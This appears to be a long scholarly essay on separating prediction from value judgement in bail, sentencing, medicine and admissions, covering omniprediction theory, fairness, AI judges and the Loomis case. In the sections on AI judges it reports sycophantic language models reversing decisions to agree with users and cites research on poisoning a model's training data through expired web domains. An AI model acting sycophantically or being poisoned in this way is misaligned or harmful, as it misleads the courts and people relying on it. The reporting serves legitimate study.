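Here x stands for the facts about a case and y for the outcome. The function k turns the probability into the best action for the loss function ℓ, as the cut-off formula does for error costs. H is the comparison class, a set of rival decision rules, and ε is a small allowance for error.

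Suppose H contains every rule that adds up points for the nine facts in the Public Safety Assessment and detains people above some total. A county with an omnipredictor could wait until after training to state how bad false positives are relative to false negatives. It would then do almost as well as if it had started with that judgement and found the best points rule for it. This is useful because the best rule of a simple kind can change with the judgement. Gopalan and colleagues give an example in which the best weights for two facts shift as false positives become worse relative to false negatives, so adjusting a single points total would not suit everyone.

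However, the guarantee is only relative to H. If every points rule predicts violence badly, the omnipredictor may also predict it badly. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, explain why researchers accept this limit. Without a comparison class such as H, the system would have to learn the true probability for every combination of facts. With nine facts that can each take any value in a range, halving the worst-case error takes about 2,000 times as much data.

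Gopalan and colleagues built their omnipredictors from multicalibration, which requires predictions to be calibrated within many overlapping groups as well as overall. Other researchers had proposed it to protect minorities from inaccurate predictions. It also protects users who weigh errors in unusual ways, at least for convex losses, roughly those in which each further step away from the right answer adds at least as much loss as the step before.

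Since then, the amount of data needed for this flexibility has fallen sharply. With one earlier method, halving the allowance ε could take about 1,000 times as many cases. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) reduced this to about four times, nearly the same as for a system trained for a single loss function, and covered a much wider range of losses. But its omnipredictors used random numbers when making predictions, so two defendants with identical records could get different scores, and a court could hardly defend jailing only one of them because of a random number. Gibbs and Tibshirani removed the randomness for proper scoring rules, and *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) removed it for the wider range without needing appreciably more data.

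*Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) extended the guarantee to users who care about particular groups. In its example, an intensive-care doctor, a discharge planner and an actuary use the same predictions but worry about different patients and different errors. For each group and each loss function, the system must do almost as well as the best rule in H. The allowance for error grows as a group gets smaller, and for a group with 1% of the population it is ten times as large as for the whole population.

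The users have to choose the groups and the comparison class before training. The list of permitted loss functions can be so broad that it hardly restricts anyone, so a county can wait until after training to decide how much weight to give each kind of error, but it must decide beforehand which groups' predictions must be reliable. If nobody lists Native American women as a group, the theorem gives no specific guarantee for them. The results are also mostly mathematical so far. Gibbs and Tibshirani tested several methods on simulated data and sales forecasts, which are quite different from court cases.

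### Fairness and the predictor

An institution might want to build in values besides error costs. A college might want to admit more students from poor families, or a county might want to jail fewer people from a group that the police have treated unfairly. Much of the research on fair algorithms defines a fair predictor and then trains the most accurate system that meets the definition.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that a preference for fairness may justify different cut-offs for different groups, but shouldn't change the predictor. In data on college admissions, they found that including factors such as race could make the results both fairer and more efficient. In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) extend the argument to a social planner, an imagined official who builds the predictor and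 cares about both efficiency and equality. Even if the data are biased, the planner trains the system the same way as someone with no interest in equality, as long as the data contain some information about the outcome.

Suppose a college predicts each applicant's chance of graduating and admits those with at least 60%. To admit more students from poor families, it could lower the cut-off for them to 50%. It could also add 10 percentage points to their predictions and keep a single cut-off, which would admit the same people. But then its records would show a 60% chance for a student whose real chance is 50%, and the staff who assign tutors would rely on a false number.

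The result depends on how the planner judges success. Rambachan and colleagues start from a measure of social welfare that counts only the outcomes of decisions and gives explicit weight to equality. Someone who thinks the state wrongs people by using their race to predict their behaviour, even when the results help them, would reject that measure and hold that fairness does restrict the predictor.

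Biased data also cause more trouble in practice than the theorem suggests. A planner who knows how much arrests overstate one group's offending can correct for it in the cut-off. But where nobody can measure undetected crime, the planner has to guess the size of the correction. The theorem does show that hiding the guess in the training process wouldn't improve it.

Rambachan and colleagues also consider a private firm that builds the system and may want to discriminate. They conclude that regulators should require the firm to disclose its algorithm but shouldn't otherwise restrict how it trains the system. This conclusion depends heavily on disclosure, so it doesn't apply to a firm that keeps its model secret.

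### Language models that stop when a cost is missing

A language model can answer a single question with both a probability and a recommendation, so its users may not notice that it has supplied a value judgement for them. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tried to train six small models not to do this. The models were of the kind an organisation might run on its own computers to keep data private.

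Researchers wrote 200 short cases from public datasets in fields such as medicine, finance and education. Each model first gave the probability of an outcome from the facts alone. It then received the same facts with the costs of the two possible errors, and had to give a probability and a decision. In one case, a student had failed every course. Unnecessary support would cost 100 and a missed chance to prevent a dropout would cost 1,000, so the student should get support if the probability of dropping out was above about 9%.

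When asked to answer without reasoning, the untrained models contradicted their own stated probabilities in a quarter to a half of their decisions. Mentioning costs also shifted those probabilities, typically by about 20 percentage points more than random variation would explain. Uygun Tunç and Tunç warned about this second failure in scientists, who may let the stakes influence their estimates of the facts. Additional training on worked examples reduced both failures, though the models still did worse when a question presented the costs in an unfamiliar form.

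In a second test, Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both error costs with an irrelevant sentence of the same length in half of the cases. In the student's case, they replaced the cost of unnecessary support with a remark that the support takes about 45 minutes. The correct response was to give the probability, name the missing cost and make no decision. Untrained models that answered without reasoning identified which costs were present or missing in only 11% to 43% of cases. After training, one model did so in 85% of cases and the other five in at least 93%.

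The models trained to spot missing costs made worse decisions when nothing was missing, and misapplied the costs in 12% to 27% of those cases. Yamin and colleagues therefore combined two models. The first checks whether all the costs are there and passes only complete cases to the second, which works out the decision. This arrangement was the most accurate one tested for five of the six models, and it handled 88% to 99% of all cases correctly.

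These scores measure whether a decision follows from the model's own probability, not whether the probability is right. The cases also had only two possible actions and two types of error, each weighted by severity. Even so, the work suggests a safeguard: a hospital could require its system to give only a probability unless someone has entered the error weights. This wouldn't establish whether the person who entered "1,000" had the authority to choose that number.

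### What the theorems take for granted

All of these results assume that somebody has already chosen the outcome to predict. If a hospital trained a perfect omnipredictor of next year's medical spending, no weighting of errors would turn it into a predictor of illness. People can decide how much weight to give each kind of error after training, because those weights are applied to the predicted probability, but predicting a different outcome requires training again.

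The results also depend on someone eventually being able to put numbers on the harms involved. Stevenson and Mayson's respondents disagreed widely about how much time in jail is as bad as a serious assault. A county that trains its system first has more time to debate this but may not reach an answer. Someone who believes that preventive detention violates a right, whatever harm it prevents, could not supply such a number.

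Most of this mathematics assumes that a prediction does not affect the outcome, but in medicine a prediction can bring about the outcome it describes. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Tests suggest severe brain damage, and his doctors expect a very poor recovery at best. They and his family agree to withdraw life support, and Hans dies. Withdrawing it may have been a reasonable choice in his interests, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will find out.

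Evidence from other patients shows that such mistakes are possible. The review *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* cites a study of people with brain injuries who had arrived at hospital with the lowest possible score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard test of consciousness. Six months later, 14.5% had recovered well. If doctors had withdrawn treatment from all of them on the first day, all would have died, and a system that gave each of them a 100% chance of death would have had a perfect Brier score. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues point out that an accurate model can still cause this kind of harm.

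The problem can get worse when hospitals retrain a system on its own results. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that decides who may receive ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model predicts a lower chance for people with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they stop receiving ECMO and more of them die. If ECMO later improved enough to save many such patients, the hospital's records wouldn't show it, because none of them would have had the treatment.

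A cut-off chosen after training doesn't solve this, because the cut-off determines which outcomes the hospital will see. The hospital could instead predict survival with and without treatment, but to learn how many patients survive with treatment, it has to keep treating some whom it expects to die. The Neurocritical Care Society recommends waiting at least 72 hours after a severe brain injury before deciding to withdraw treatment, because early predictions are so uncertain. A longer wait would reveal more mistakes, but it would also prolong the treatment of people who may never recover and occupy beds that others need.

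## Why should a human make the value judgement at all?

In the cases so far, people made the value judgements. The hospital decided how much worse a missed pneumonia is than a false alarm, and the county decided how many needless detentions it would accept to prevent an assault. A language model can now answer such questions too, and give reasons. If its answers were as good as a judge's or a doctor's, it isn't obvious why a human should have to make the judgement.

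Some people who insist on human judgement want a human to decide every case, so that each defendant faces a person. Others only want humans to choose the rule and be able to change it, even if a machine applies it. With speed cameras, for example, officials set the limit, and often nobody considers whether a driver had a good excuse unless the driver contests the fine.

The five main arguments for keeping value judgements with humans concern competence, accountability, legitimacy, reciprocity and moral understanding. The argument from competence gets weaker as machines improve, but the other four would mostly still apply to a machine that never misjudged anything.

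### Competence

Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, thinks a judge needs "an ability to empathise with human beings", which AI lacks. According to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* (2026), he also considers moral and emotional responses an important part of judging. The argument can be put like this:

1. A good value judgement takes account of everything that matters in a case and gives each thing its proper weight.
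2. This takes empathy and experience of life, which machines don't have.
3. Whoever makes value judgements best should make them.
4. So humans should make them.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had considered in an earlier experiment, based on the real trial of a Yugoslav general. The experiment varied whether precedent favoured upholding or overturning the conviction, and whether the defendant regretted the war and later worked for reconciliation or mocked the tribunal. The judges were more likely to rule for the sympathetic defendant, although sympathy had no legal relevance, and they tended to discount the precedent. GPT-4o followed the precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, as law students had done in the same experiment. Prompting it to act more like the judges didn't work. In the journal version,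 Posner and Saran (2026) report that other language models largely behaved the same way.

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) gave GPT-5 a more ordinary case, a car accident that 61 federal judges had already considered. A driver had badly injured his friend, and her damages for pain and similar harms came to $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska has no cap. The judges had to decide which state's law applied. Some imagined sitting in Wyoming, where a firm rule selects the state in which the accident happened. Others imagined sitting in South Dakota, where a looser standard pointed to the state where both friends lived. The judges chose the legally correct state 52% of the time, and GPT-5 chose it every time.

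Posner and Saran warn against concluding that GPT-5 is the better judge. A loose standard gives judges discretion, so some of the "errors" may have been legitimate. Judges may also depart from the letter of the law to do justice, but that defence is less convincing here because the judges in this experiment didn't favour the more sympathetic party.

Both experiments had a legally correct answer, so they mainly tested whether a model follows the law. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, by Suttle and Lillis (2026), examined harder questions, using 15 appeals on which real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments, covering both sides of every case. Another 20 models, or versions of models with different settings, acted as judges and made about 24,000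 decisions. Before each decision, the judge received one argument from each side, written by different advocates.

Since each advocate appeared at random on either side, a judge that ignored the advocates' skill should have let each of them win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measured departures from this with

persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins and n is the number of cases between them. If one advocate wins 75 cases out of 100, the result is 0.25. The scale runs from 0, when the wins are equal, to 0.5, when one advocate wins everything. On average, the stronger advocate in a pair won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. In contests between the strongest and weakest advocates, the range was 63% to over 90%.

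A judge should be open to good arguments, so some influence from skilled advocates is desirable. Being influenced by the order of presentation is harder to excuse. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties and their arguments in the cases between the strongest and weakest advocates, the winner changed in 11% of cases for the steadiest judge and 58% for the least steady. The least steady judge was a small version of GPT-5 with little time to reason. Skilled advocates had also swayed it least, probably because it was close to guessing.

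No human judges took part, so the study doesn't show that machines are easier to sway than people. Model size also mattered. In a third test, each model decided a case without hearing any arguments, then decided it again after reading an argument for the other side. The large commercial models changed 7% to 19% of their decisions, and the small models changed 29% to 86%. But one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large model, changed 11% of its decisions when it saw only the opposing argument and 55% when the conversation also included its own earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this increase to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that comes from training models to be helpful.

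These are faults in particular models, most of them released in 2025, so they are a poor basis for a permanent rule. If competence were the only reason to prefer humans, we would have to stop preferring them for each kind of decision as soon as machines did better at it.

A defender of the argument could reply that nobody can tell when that has happened. We can check whether 20% of the people with a predicted 20% risk are arrested, but we can't check whether preventing a burglary justified a month in jail. This is true of human judges as well as machines, however capable, so it isn't a reason to trust the humans more. Because neither can be checked, though, the weights should stay where people can see and dispute them, whoever proposed them.

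### Are human judges any better?

Human judges often disagree with each other and are sometimes inconsistent themselves. In *Governing by Algorithm?*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2022) distinguishes bias, which pushes decisions in one direction, from noise, which is unwanted variation between them. If two similar offenders get different sentences because they came before different judges, how much weight the state gives their liberty depends on luck. Sunstein argues that algorithms eliminate noise and can reduce bias, but accepts that they can also perpetuate discrimination in the data.

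*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) gives some support to this view. It compared sentences chosen by language models with those chosen by human judges. Every model's sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The study treats this closeness as a sign of accuracy, which seems too generous. If the judges were all too harsh, their average would be too harsh, and a machine that always chose it would still score perfectly.

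Sunstein's point about noise is right for a points system like the Public Safety Assessment, which always gives the same score for the same nine facts. It is less clearly right for language models. Suttle and Lillis got different winners when they changed the order of the arguments, and Posner and Saran cite research in which some models gave unstable answers to up to half of the questions when asked them repeatedly.

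Even a perfectly consistent model would still favor some values over others. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems gave 158,388 answers about whether someone should break a contract when a better opportunity comes along and they can fully compensate the other side. In the basic version, GPT-5 advised breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Lawyers and philosophers have long disagreed about this question, so a court that chose either model would be taking a side, perhaps without knowing it.

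If one model decided every case, its mistakes would affect similar cases everywhere. Disagreement among human judges is unfair to the people who get the harsher judge, but it makes open questions easier to notice. A single model would also be a tempting target for manipulation. A speaker in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* cites research by Google scientists in which spending $60 on expired web domains was enough to plant a false fact in a language model's training data.

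In *Chief Justice Robots*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2019) proposes that human evaluators compare a machine's written opinions with those of ordinary judges. If they find the machine's opinions at least as persuasive, he thinks we should accept it as a judge, however it works inside. We can't look inside human judges' heads either, and we mostly assess them by what they write.

Volokh's test is a fair test of whether a machine can justify a decision, but Suttle and Lillis's experiment shows a problem with using it to test whether the decision is right. Their strongest advocate, GPT-5.1, wrote winning arguments for both sides of the same disputes. A machine that can do this could pass the test while choosing the winner badly. The evaluators might also disagree with each other. When two law graduates judged which argument in each of 180 pairs was more likely to persuade a judge, they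 agreed on only 100 pairs, and chance alone would have produced about 90 agreements.

Human judges can also write a good opinion for a bad decision. Volokh's test is therefore a reasonable reply to anyone who says that machines can't reason like lawyers, but it doesn't answer someone who accepts that they can and still asks who authorized them to decide cases.

### Accountability

The University of Chicago's Eric Posner, one of the two researchers behind the experiments with GPT-4o and GPT-5, wants humans to decide the close cases. In a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026), he said that when a case could go either way, a person should flip the coin "so we can argue about it". His remark suggests an argument about responsibility:

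1. People harmed by a value judgement are entitled to have someone answer for it, by giving the real reasons and facing consequences if those reasons were bad.
2. Only someone with something to lose, such as a job or a reputation, can face consequences.
3. A machine has nothing to lose.
4. So a human must answer for the judgement.

Posner also doubts that a language model can meet the first half of the first premise, because the plausible legal reasons it produces may not be what led to its decision. That problem might shrink as researchers get better at studying how models work. But making a model wiser would not give it anything to lose, such as a career.

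But a person can answer for a decision without having made it. Ministers answer for decisions by officials they have never met, and hospitals pay for the faults of their equipment. Human judges often answer for little. American judges are generally immune from lawsuits over their rulings, and juries usually give no reasons. If a named official took responsibility for a machine judge, there might be more accountability than there is now.

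An official can answer for a value judgement only if they had some control over it. Suppose a county sets a cut-off of 20% predicted risk for detention and a machine applies it. The official who signed the policy can explain why a missed arrest counts as four times as bad as a needless detention, and can lose an election over it. Now suppose a language model weighs those harms case by case, with no set policy. The official didn't choose the weights and may not be able to find out what they were, so they can answer only for choosing the model. Having a clerk approve the model's decisions wouldn't help much, since the clerk would take the blame for a judgement they hadn't made.

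Accountability therefore requires a person who set the rule, knows what it is and can change or suspend it. It doesn't require a human to decide each case if the rule already settles the value question. If the rule leaves that question open, as when a judge has to weigh a defendant's sick child against a neighbour's fear, accountability is a reason to have a human do the weighing.

### Legitimacy

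Someone who knows best doesn't automatically have the right to rule. A doctor may know better than a patient how the patient should eat, but can't order the patient's lunch. The philosopher David Estlund used this gap between expertise and authority to argue against government by experts, and John Danaher (2016) extended the argument to machines in *The Threat of Algocracy*. "Algocracy" means rule by algorithm. In simplified form, Danaher's argument is:

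1. Public power is legitimate only if the people under it can understand how it is used and take some part in the decisions.
2. Many algorithmic systems work in ways that people can't follow.
3. The more that public decisions depend on such systems, the less people can understand them or take part.
4. So relying on these systems threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, even if the results are good.

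Danaher considers several remedies, including human review and technology to help people keep up with the machines, but doubts that any will be enough.

In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Reuben Binns (2018) reaches the more practical conclusion that anyone who uses an algorithm to make decisions about other people should be able to defend both the factual assumptions and the values behind its outputs in terms those people could accept. He draws on public reason, the idea, associated with John Rawls, that rules binding everyone need a justification that people with different religions and moral views could all reasonably accept. A county could try to defend its 20% cut-off in this way. Citing the model's output would not be a defence, because it gives a defendant who disagrees no justification to assess.

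But many human decisions would also fail the requirement in Danaher's first premise. A defendant who loses a short bail hearing may never learn what mattered most to the judge. The Public Safety Assessment's points table and release matrix are much easier to follow, and a county can debate them in public before applying them. On this argument, a simple published rule run by a computer could be more legitimate than an experienced judge acting on instinct.

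Danaher's concern about understanding may also fade if machines produce better explanations of their decisions, or if researchers find better ways to explain them. The question of authority would remain, because even a machine with perfect moral judgement and a clear explanation for every decision would need someone's permission to jail people.

If a parliament voted to let a language model decide all bail cases according to the model's own values, the vote would give the arrangement some legitimacy. But if nobody could say which values the model would apply, the legislators wouldn't know what they had approved. A later update might also change those values without another vote. Permission seems more legitimate when it covers a stated rule, lasts for a limited time and can be withdrawn. Humans must therefore set the rule and be able to revise it, but they needn't decide every case.

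Lord Sumption predicts that people will accept bad news less readily from a machine than from a human. That may be true now, and a court has practical reasons to care about it. But people may get used to machine judges, as they have to cash machines, and still be wrong to accept them. Binns's test depends on what people could reasonably accept, so a change in habits wouldn't settle whether machine judges pass it.

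### Reciprocity

Jurors can end up in the dock themselves. In Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, this possibility becomes the main reason to keep human judgement even when machines do better:

1. In a democracy, people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgement themselves.
2. A machine can't be put on trial or sent to prison in any meaningful sense.
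3. So a machine that judges people violates democratic equality, however good its decisions are.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that those who judge others should also be subject to judgment, an ideal they call "role-reversibility". A juror who thinks "that could have been me" is taking part in self-government, while a machine imposes a decision from outside. They think the legal system will be ready for robot judges only when robots can also be defendants.

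Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility matters because of what it achieves. Human judges may need it to achieve those ends, but a machine judge might achieve them without it. For example, role-reversibility might serve to stop judges from making harsh rules that they will never suffer under. Citizens who wrote the machine's rules and lived under them would have the same reason for restraint. Stevenson and Mayson's survey, in which respondents imagined both the jail time and the crime happening to themselves, shows one way to build this into a rule.

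Role-reversibility also describes real courts imperfectly. A federal judge is unlikely ever to be arrested and held because they can't afford bail. A machine following a rule written by former prisoners and crime victims might come closer to that ideal than a judge who has never met either.

In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that role-reversibility makes mercy possible. They consider mercy essential to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. A machine could hand out shorter sentences, but if its rule gave six months off to everyone with a sick child, a defendant with a sick child would be owed the reduction, whereas mercy is usually thought to be a gift. And if mercy means that a person who might have needed forgiveness chooses to give it, a machine could not show it, however capable it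 was.

It is harder to say how much this is worth. The judges in the war crimes experiment were more lenient with a defendant who had shown remorse, even though remorse was legally irrelevant to the question they were deciding. Some people would call that mercy, but the unsympathetic defendant, who had the same legal case, could fairly call it bias. A court can reduce the conflict by deciding guilt by strict rules and leaving room for mercy in the sentence, but some offenders will still receive less mercy than others for no good reason.

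This is the strongest of the five arguments for having a human decide every case, but it applies to a limited range of decisions. It fits criminal trials and sentencing, where a community condemns one of its members. It has little to do with ranking patients for a liver or setting the interest rate on a loan, since nobody is passing judgement on the patient or the borrower. And anyone persuaded by Ebrahimi Afrouzi would ask only that the people who write the rule also be subject to it.

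### Moral understanding

It is usually sensible to rely on a weather forecast even if you know nothing about meteorology, but relying on another person's word about right and wrong seems odder. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend and believes the friend's answer that eating meat is wrong. Eleanor may now know that it is wrong, but she doesn't understand why.

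By understanding, Hills means a set of abilities, including being able to explain in one's own words why something is wrong and to work out the answer in similar cases. The argument is roughly as follows:

1. On most factual questions, we mainly want the right answer, so it is fine to take it from a reliable source.
2. On moral questions, we also want to understand the answer, because acting well includes acting for the right reasons.
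3. Taking someone's word for it gives us the answer without the understanding.
4. So we have strong reasons not to simply defer to others on moral questions, even if they are reliable.

Hills's objection applies however skilled the adviser is, so it covers a machine of any ability. But it doesn't apply equally to every question a judge might ask. The University of Chicago's account of Posner's lecture mentions a federal appeals judge who asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. That is partly a question about how people use a word, and a reliable answer could be useful even without an explanation. The objection would apply if the judge asked how many months in prison a robbery deserves and copied down the answer.

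Paulina Sliwa's *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) argues that people who know they are biased or confused about a moral question can act responsibly by deferring to someone with better judgement. A judge whose record shows harsher sentences for one group has this kind of reason to defer. And a defendant facing five years in prison probably cares more about getting the right sentence than about the quality of the judge's moral understanding.

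For a single urgent decision, Sliwa seems right. But a judge who relies on the machine for years won't be able to tell when a new kind of case falls outside the machine's competence, or explain to a defendant why the sentence is fair. As a middle course between deferring to the machine and ignoring it, the judge can ask it for the best arguments on each side and decide which are convincing. This could improve the judge's moral understanding, although Suttle and Lillis's results suggest that a skilled advocate can easily make either side look convincing.

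Hills's argument also doesn't cover a machine that decides alone. The argument is against a human decision-maker rubber-stamping a machine's moral advice, and in this case no human decision-maker is deferring. To rule this case out, we would have to say that the public defers when it hands over a whole class of moral questions. That seems plausible, and it implies that the people who make the rule should understand the reasons for it well enough to recognise when it has stopped making sense. They needn't be present in every case, unless the rule leaves a moral question open. A machine that predicts what a particular patient would want is different, because it would be reporting the patient's values and not supplying its own.

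### A right to a human, or to a good machine?

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq concludes that there is no general case for a legal right to a human decision. He examines four possible grounds for one: that humans are more accurate overall, that people have an interest in taking part and hearing reasons, that machines don't give proper reasons or treat people as individuals, and that machine decisions have harmful side effects on others. He finds that none of these grounds reliably distinguishes human decisions from machine ones. For example, some machines are more accurate than the officials they would replace, and many official decisions already involve no hearing and little explanation.

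Huq would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" over a right to a human one. Calibration here includes protection against discrimination, unfair procedures and invasions of privacy, as well as a match between predicted and actual rates. A right to a human decision might only move a person's case from a flawed machine to a tired official. With a right to a well-calibrated decision, that person could go to court because the system was badly built, and a judge could order the agency to fix it for everyone.

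This is a good answer to people who want a human mainly to catch errors. A defendant with a wrong criminal record in the file needs it corrected, and a better system might do that faster than a judge. This answer also avoids forcing people to accept a worse decision just so that a human makes it.

But even a well-built system depends on value judgements that its scores can't settle. In Pennington County, the same scores could have meant jailing 790 people or 2,710, depending on the cut-off. A court enforcing Huq's right could check that the scores were accurate and that the county had treated groups fairly by some stated measure, but it couldn't work out from the scores how many needless detentions were acceptable or which measure of fairness to use. So Huq's right works best alongside a requirement that humans with the proper authority choose the rule. Defendants could then demand a publicly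 defended cut-off as well as a properly built system.

If the reciprocity argument is correct, the two rights conflict in criminal sentencing. Huq would compare how well humans and machines decide, while Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think a better sentence from a machine would still lack something the defendant is owed. One compromise would be to let the defendant choose, but a choice made under threat of a longer sentence isn't very free, and the community also has an interest in who condemns its members. Some laws already reserve certain decisions for humans without settling which of these reasons justifies it.

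Letting a machine decide is easier to justify in private disputes, because the parties can agree to it. The American Arbitration Association, which resolves disputes outside the courts, has developed a system that uses AI to decide cases more cheaply. If two companies of similar strength know how such a system works and agree to be bound by it, they have given it an authority that a machine judge in a criminal court would lack. A customer who clicks "accept" on a contract that requires the system has given it much less authority.

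## What does a judge decide once the risk score is known?

Criminal courts that use risk scores still leave the decision to a human judge. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled on how a judge may use a score.

Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, but Loomis said he had driven it only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other charges, but the plea deal let the judge take them into account. The judge believed the prosecutors' account and treated the shooting as a serious aggravating factor.

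The judge also had a report on Loomis with his COMPAS scores attached, which were high on all three risk scales (pretrial, general reoffending and violence). The report included a warning that the scores weren't meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be. In ruling out probation, the judge cited the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record, his history under supervision and the risk assessment. The two sentences added up to six years in prison and five under supervision.

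### What the Wisconsin court allowed

Loomis appealed on three grounds. The developer kept its scoring method secret, so he couldn't test the accuracy of the scores. The scores also described groups of people rather than him, and they took his sex into account.

The court rejected all three arguments. It said Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his record and could argue that the scores were wrong. It also reasoned that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both. That reasoning is about accuracy and doesn't settle whether a state should sentence people partly by sex. The court did not have to decide that question because Loomis hadn't claimed a violation of equal protection.

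Under the ruling, a judge may consider COMPAS when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether supervision in the community would be safe and effective, and which conditions to attach. The judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat it as the determining factor in whether supervision would be safe. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports that include the scores must carry written warnings, for example that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

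These limits are hard to apply separately. For a defendant on the border between probation and prison, a finding that supervision would be unsafe usually means prison. And if judges can use low scores to keep defendants out of prison, some defendants may go to prison because their scores aren't low.

Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the limit in a separate opinion, writing that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. To apply that distinction, we need to know what the judge would have done without the score. Loomis's judge later said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without it, and the Supreme Court concluded that the judge had given the scores little or no weight. But at sentencing the judge had cited them as a reason for ruling out probation. A judge's assurance is weak evidence when it comes after the defendant has challenged the sentence, even if it is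 sincere.

### What the score leaves open

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin listed four commonly accepted purposes of a sentence: deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and keeping dangerous people away from others. COMPAS estimates the risk of reoffending and identifies needs for treatment, which helps with only some of these purposes. Suppose a 19-year-old and a 50-year-old commit the same burglary, and the 19-year-old has a much higher risk score. Two judges could fully accept the scores and still disagree about the sentences. A judge who mainly wants to prevent crime has a reason to hold the 19-year-old for longer, while one who thinks punishment should match blame might give them the same sentence, or give the 19-year-old less.

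The score also doesn't show how much punishment the crime deserves. The court quoted scholars who say that courts shouldn't use risk to give offenders "more time than they morally deserve". A judge can follow that rule only after deciding what the offender deserves, and must then decide whether to show mercy.

A score also does not establish that someone is dangerous in the legal sense. COMPAS scores are ranks, not probabilities, but with either one the judge must decide how much risk is compatible with supervising someone "safely".

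Loomis's complaint about group data appeals to the ideal of individual justice, which holds that courts should judge each person on their own merits and not on what similar people have done. The court called individualised sentencing a cornerstone of Wisconsin's criminal law. It also gave an example from the state's corrections department of what can go wrong. A young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision will get a medium or high score for violence, even if they have never committed a violent offence.

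Taken literally, individual justice would rule out human forecasts too, because a judge who thinks a defendant seems dangerous is also generalising from other people. On a weaker version, which is easier to defend, the judge should look for facts that distinguish this defendant from others with the same score, and should give weight to things that matter for reasons other than prediction, such as a dying parent who depends on the defendant.

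Judges may do less of this than the ideal suggests. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail cases decided by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. They first set aside the decisions that no good simple model could reproduce, which were between 2% and 33% of cases, depending on the magistrate. For 17 of the magistrates, a sequence of at most five questions about factors such as age and pending cases reproduced at least 85% of the remaining decisions.

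That is less impressive than it sounds, because the magistrates refused release on a personal bond in 82.5% of all the cases, so always refusing would also have done fairly well. The disagreement between magistrates is more troubling. In similar cases, a magistrate reached the same result as in their own earlier cases 76% of the time, but agreed with a colleague only about 55% of the time.

The researchers also read the records for a sample of the decisions that didn't fit. Each involved a data error, a charge from outside the county that was missing from the dataset, or a detail of the case that the magistrate had mentioned but the dataset lacked. Some of these magistrates were practising individual justice, but others only had different information from what was in the dataset.

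### Do risk scores make sentencing more mechanical?

*Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion* (Pruss, 2021) argues that risk scores change how courts think about sentencing, even if the predictions are unbiased.

Legal formalists hold that the law has a fixed, discoverable meaning, so each case has one correct answer. Legal realists reply that judges' decisions do and should depend on more than the text. A scoring tool gives the same output for the same inputs, however much the world or the defendant's situation has changed. Pruss concludes that using such tools to make sentences consistent presupposes formalism.

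Facts about schooling, income and family help to predict arrests but have little to do with blame. A court that bases sentences on them is punishing to control crime rather than to give offenders what they deserve, perhaps without having chosen that purpose.

Pruss considers the objection that American courts were trying to limit judges' discretion long before COMPAS. The federal sentencing guidelines, which grew out of a 1984 law, use a grid of 258 boxes to determine the severity of a sentence, and for years they were mandatory. Pruss replies that the debate over formalism has traditionally been about guilt, while sentencing was left to judges. The guidelines stay within sentencing, whereas risk scores blur the line between guilt and sentencing by bringing a forecast of future guilt into the sentence for a present crime.

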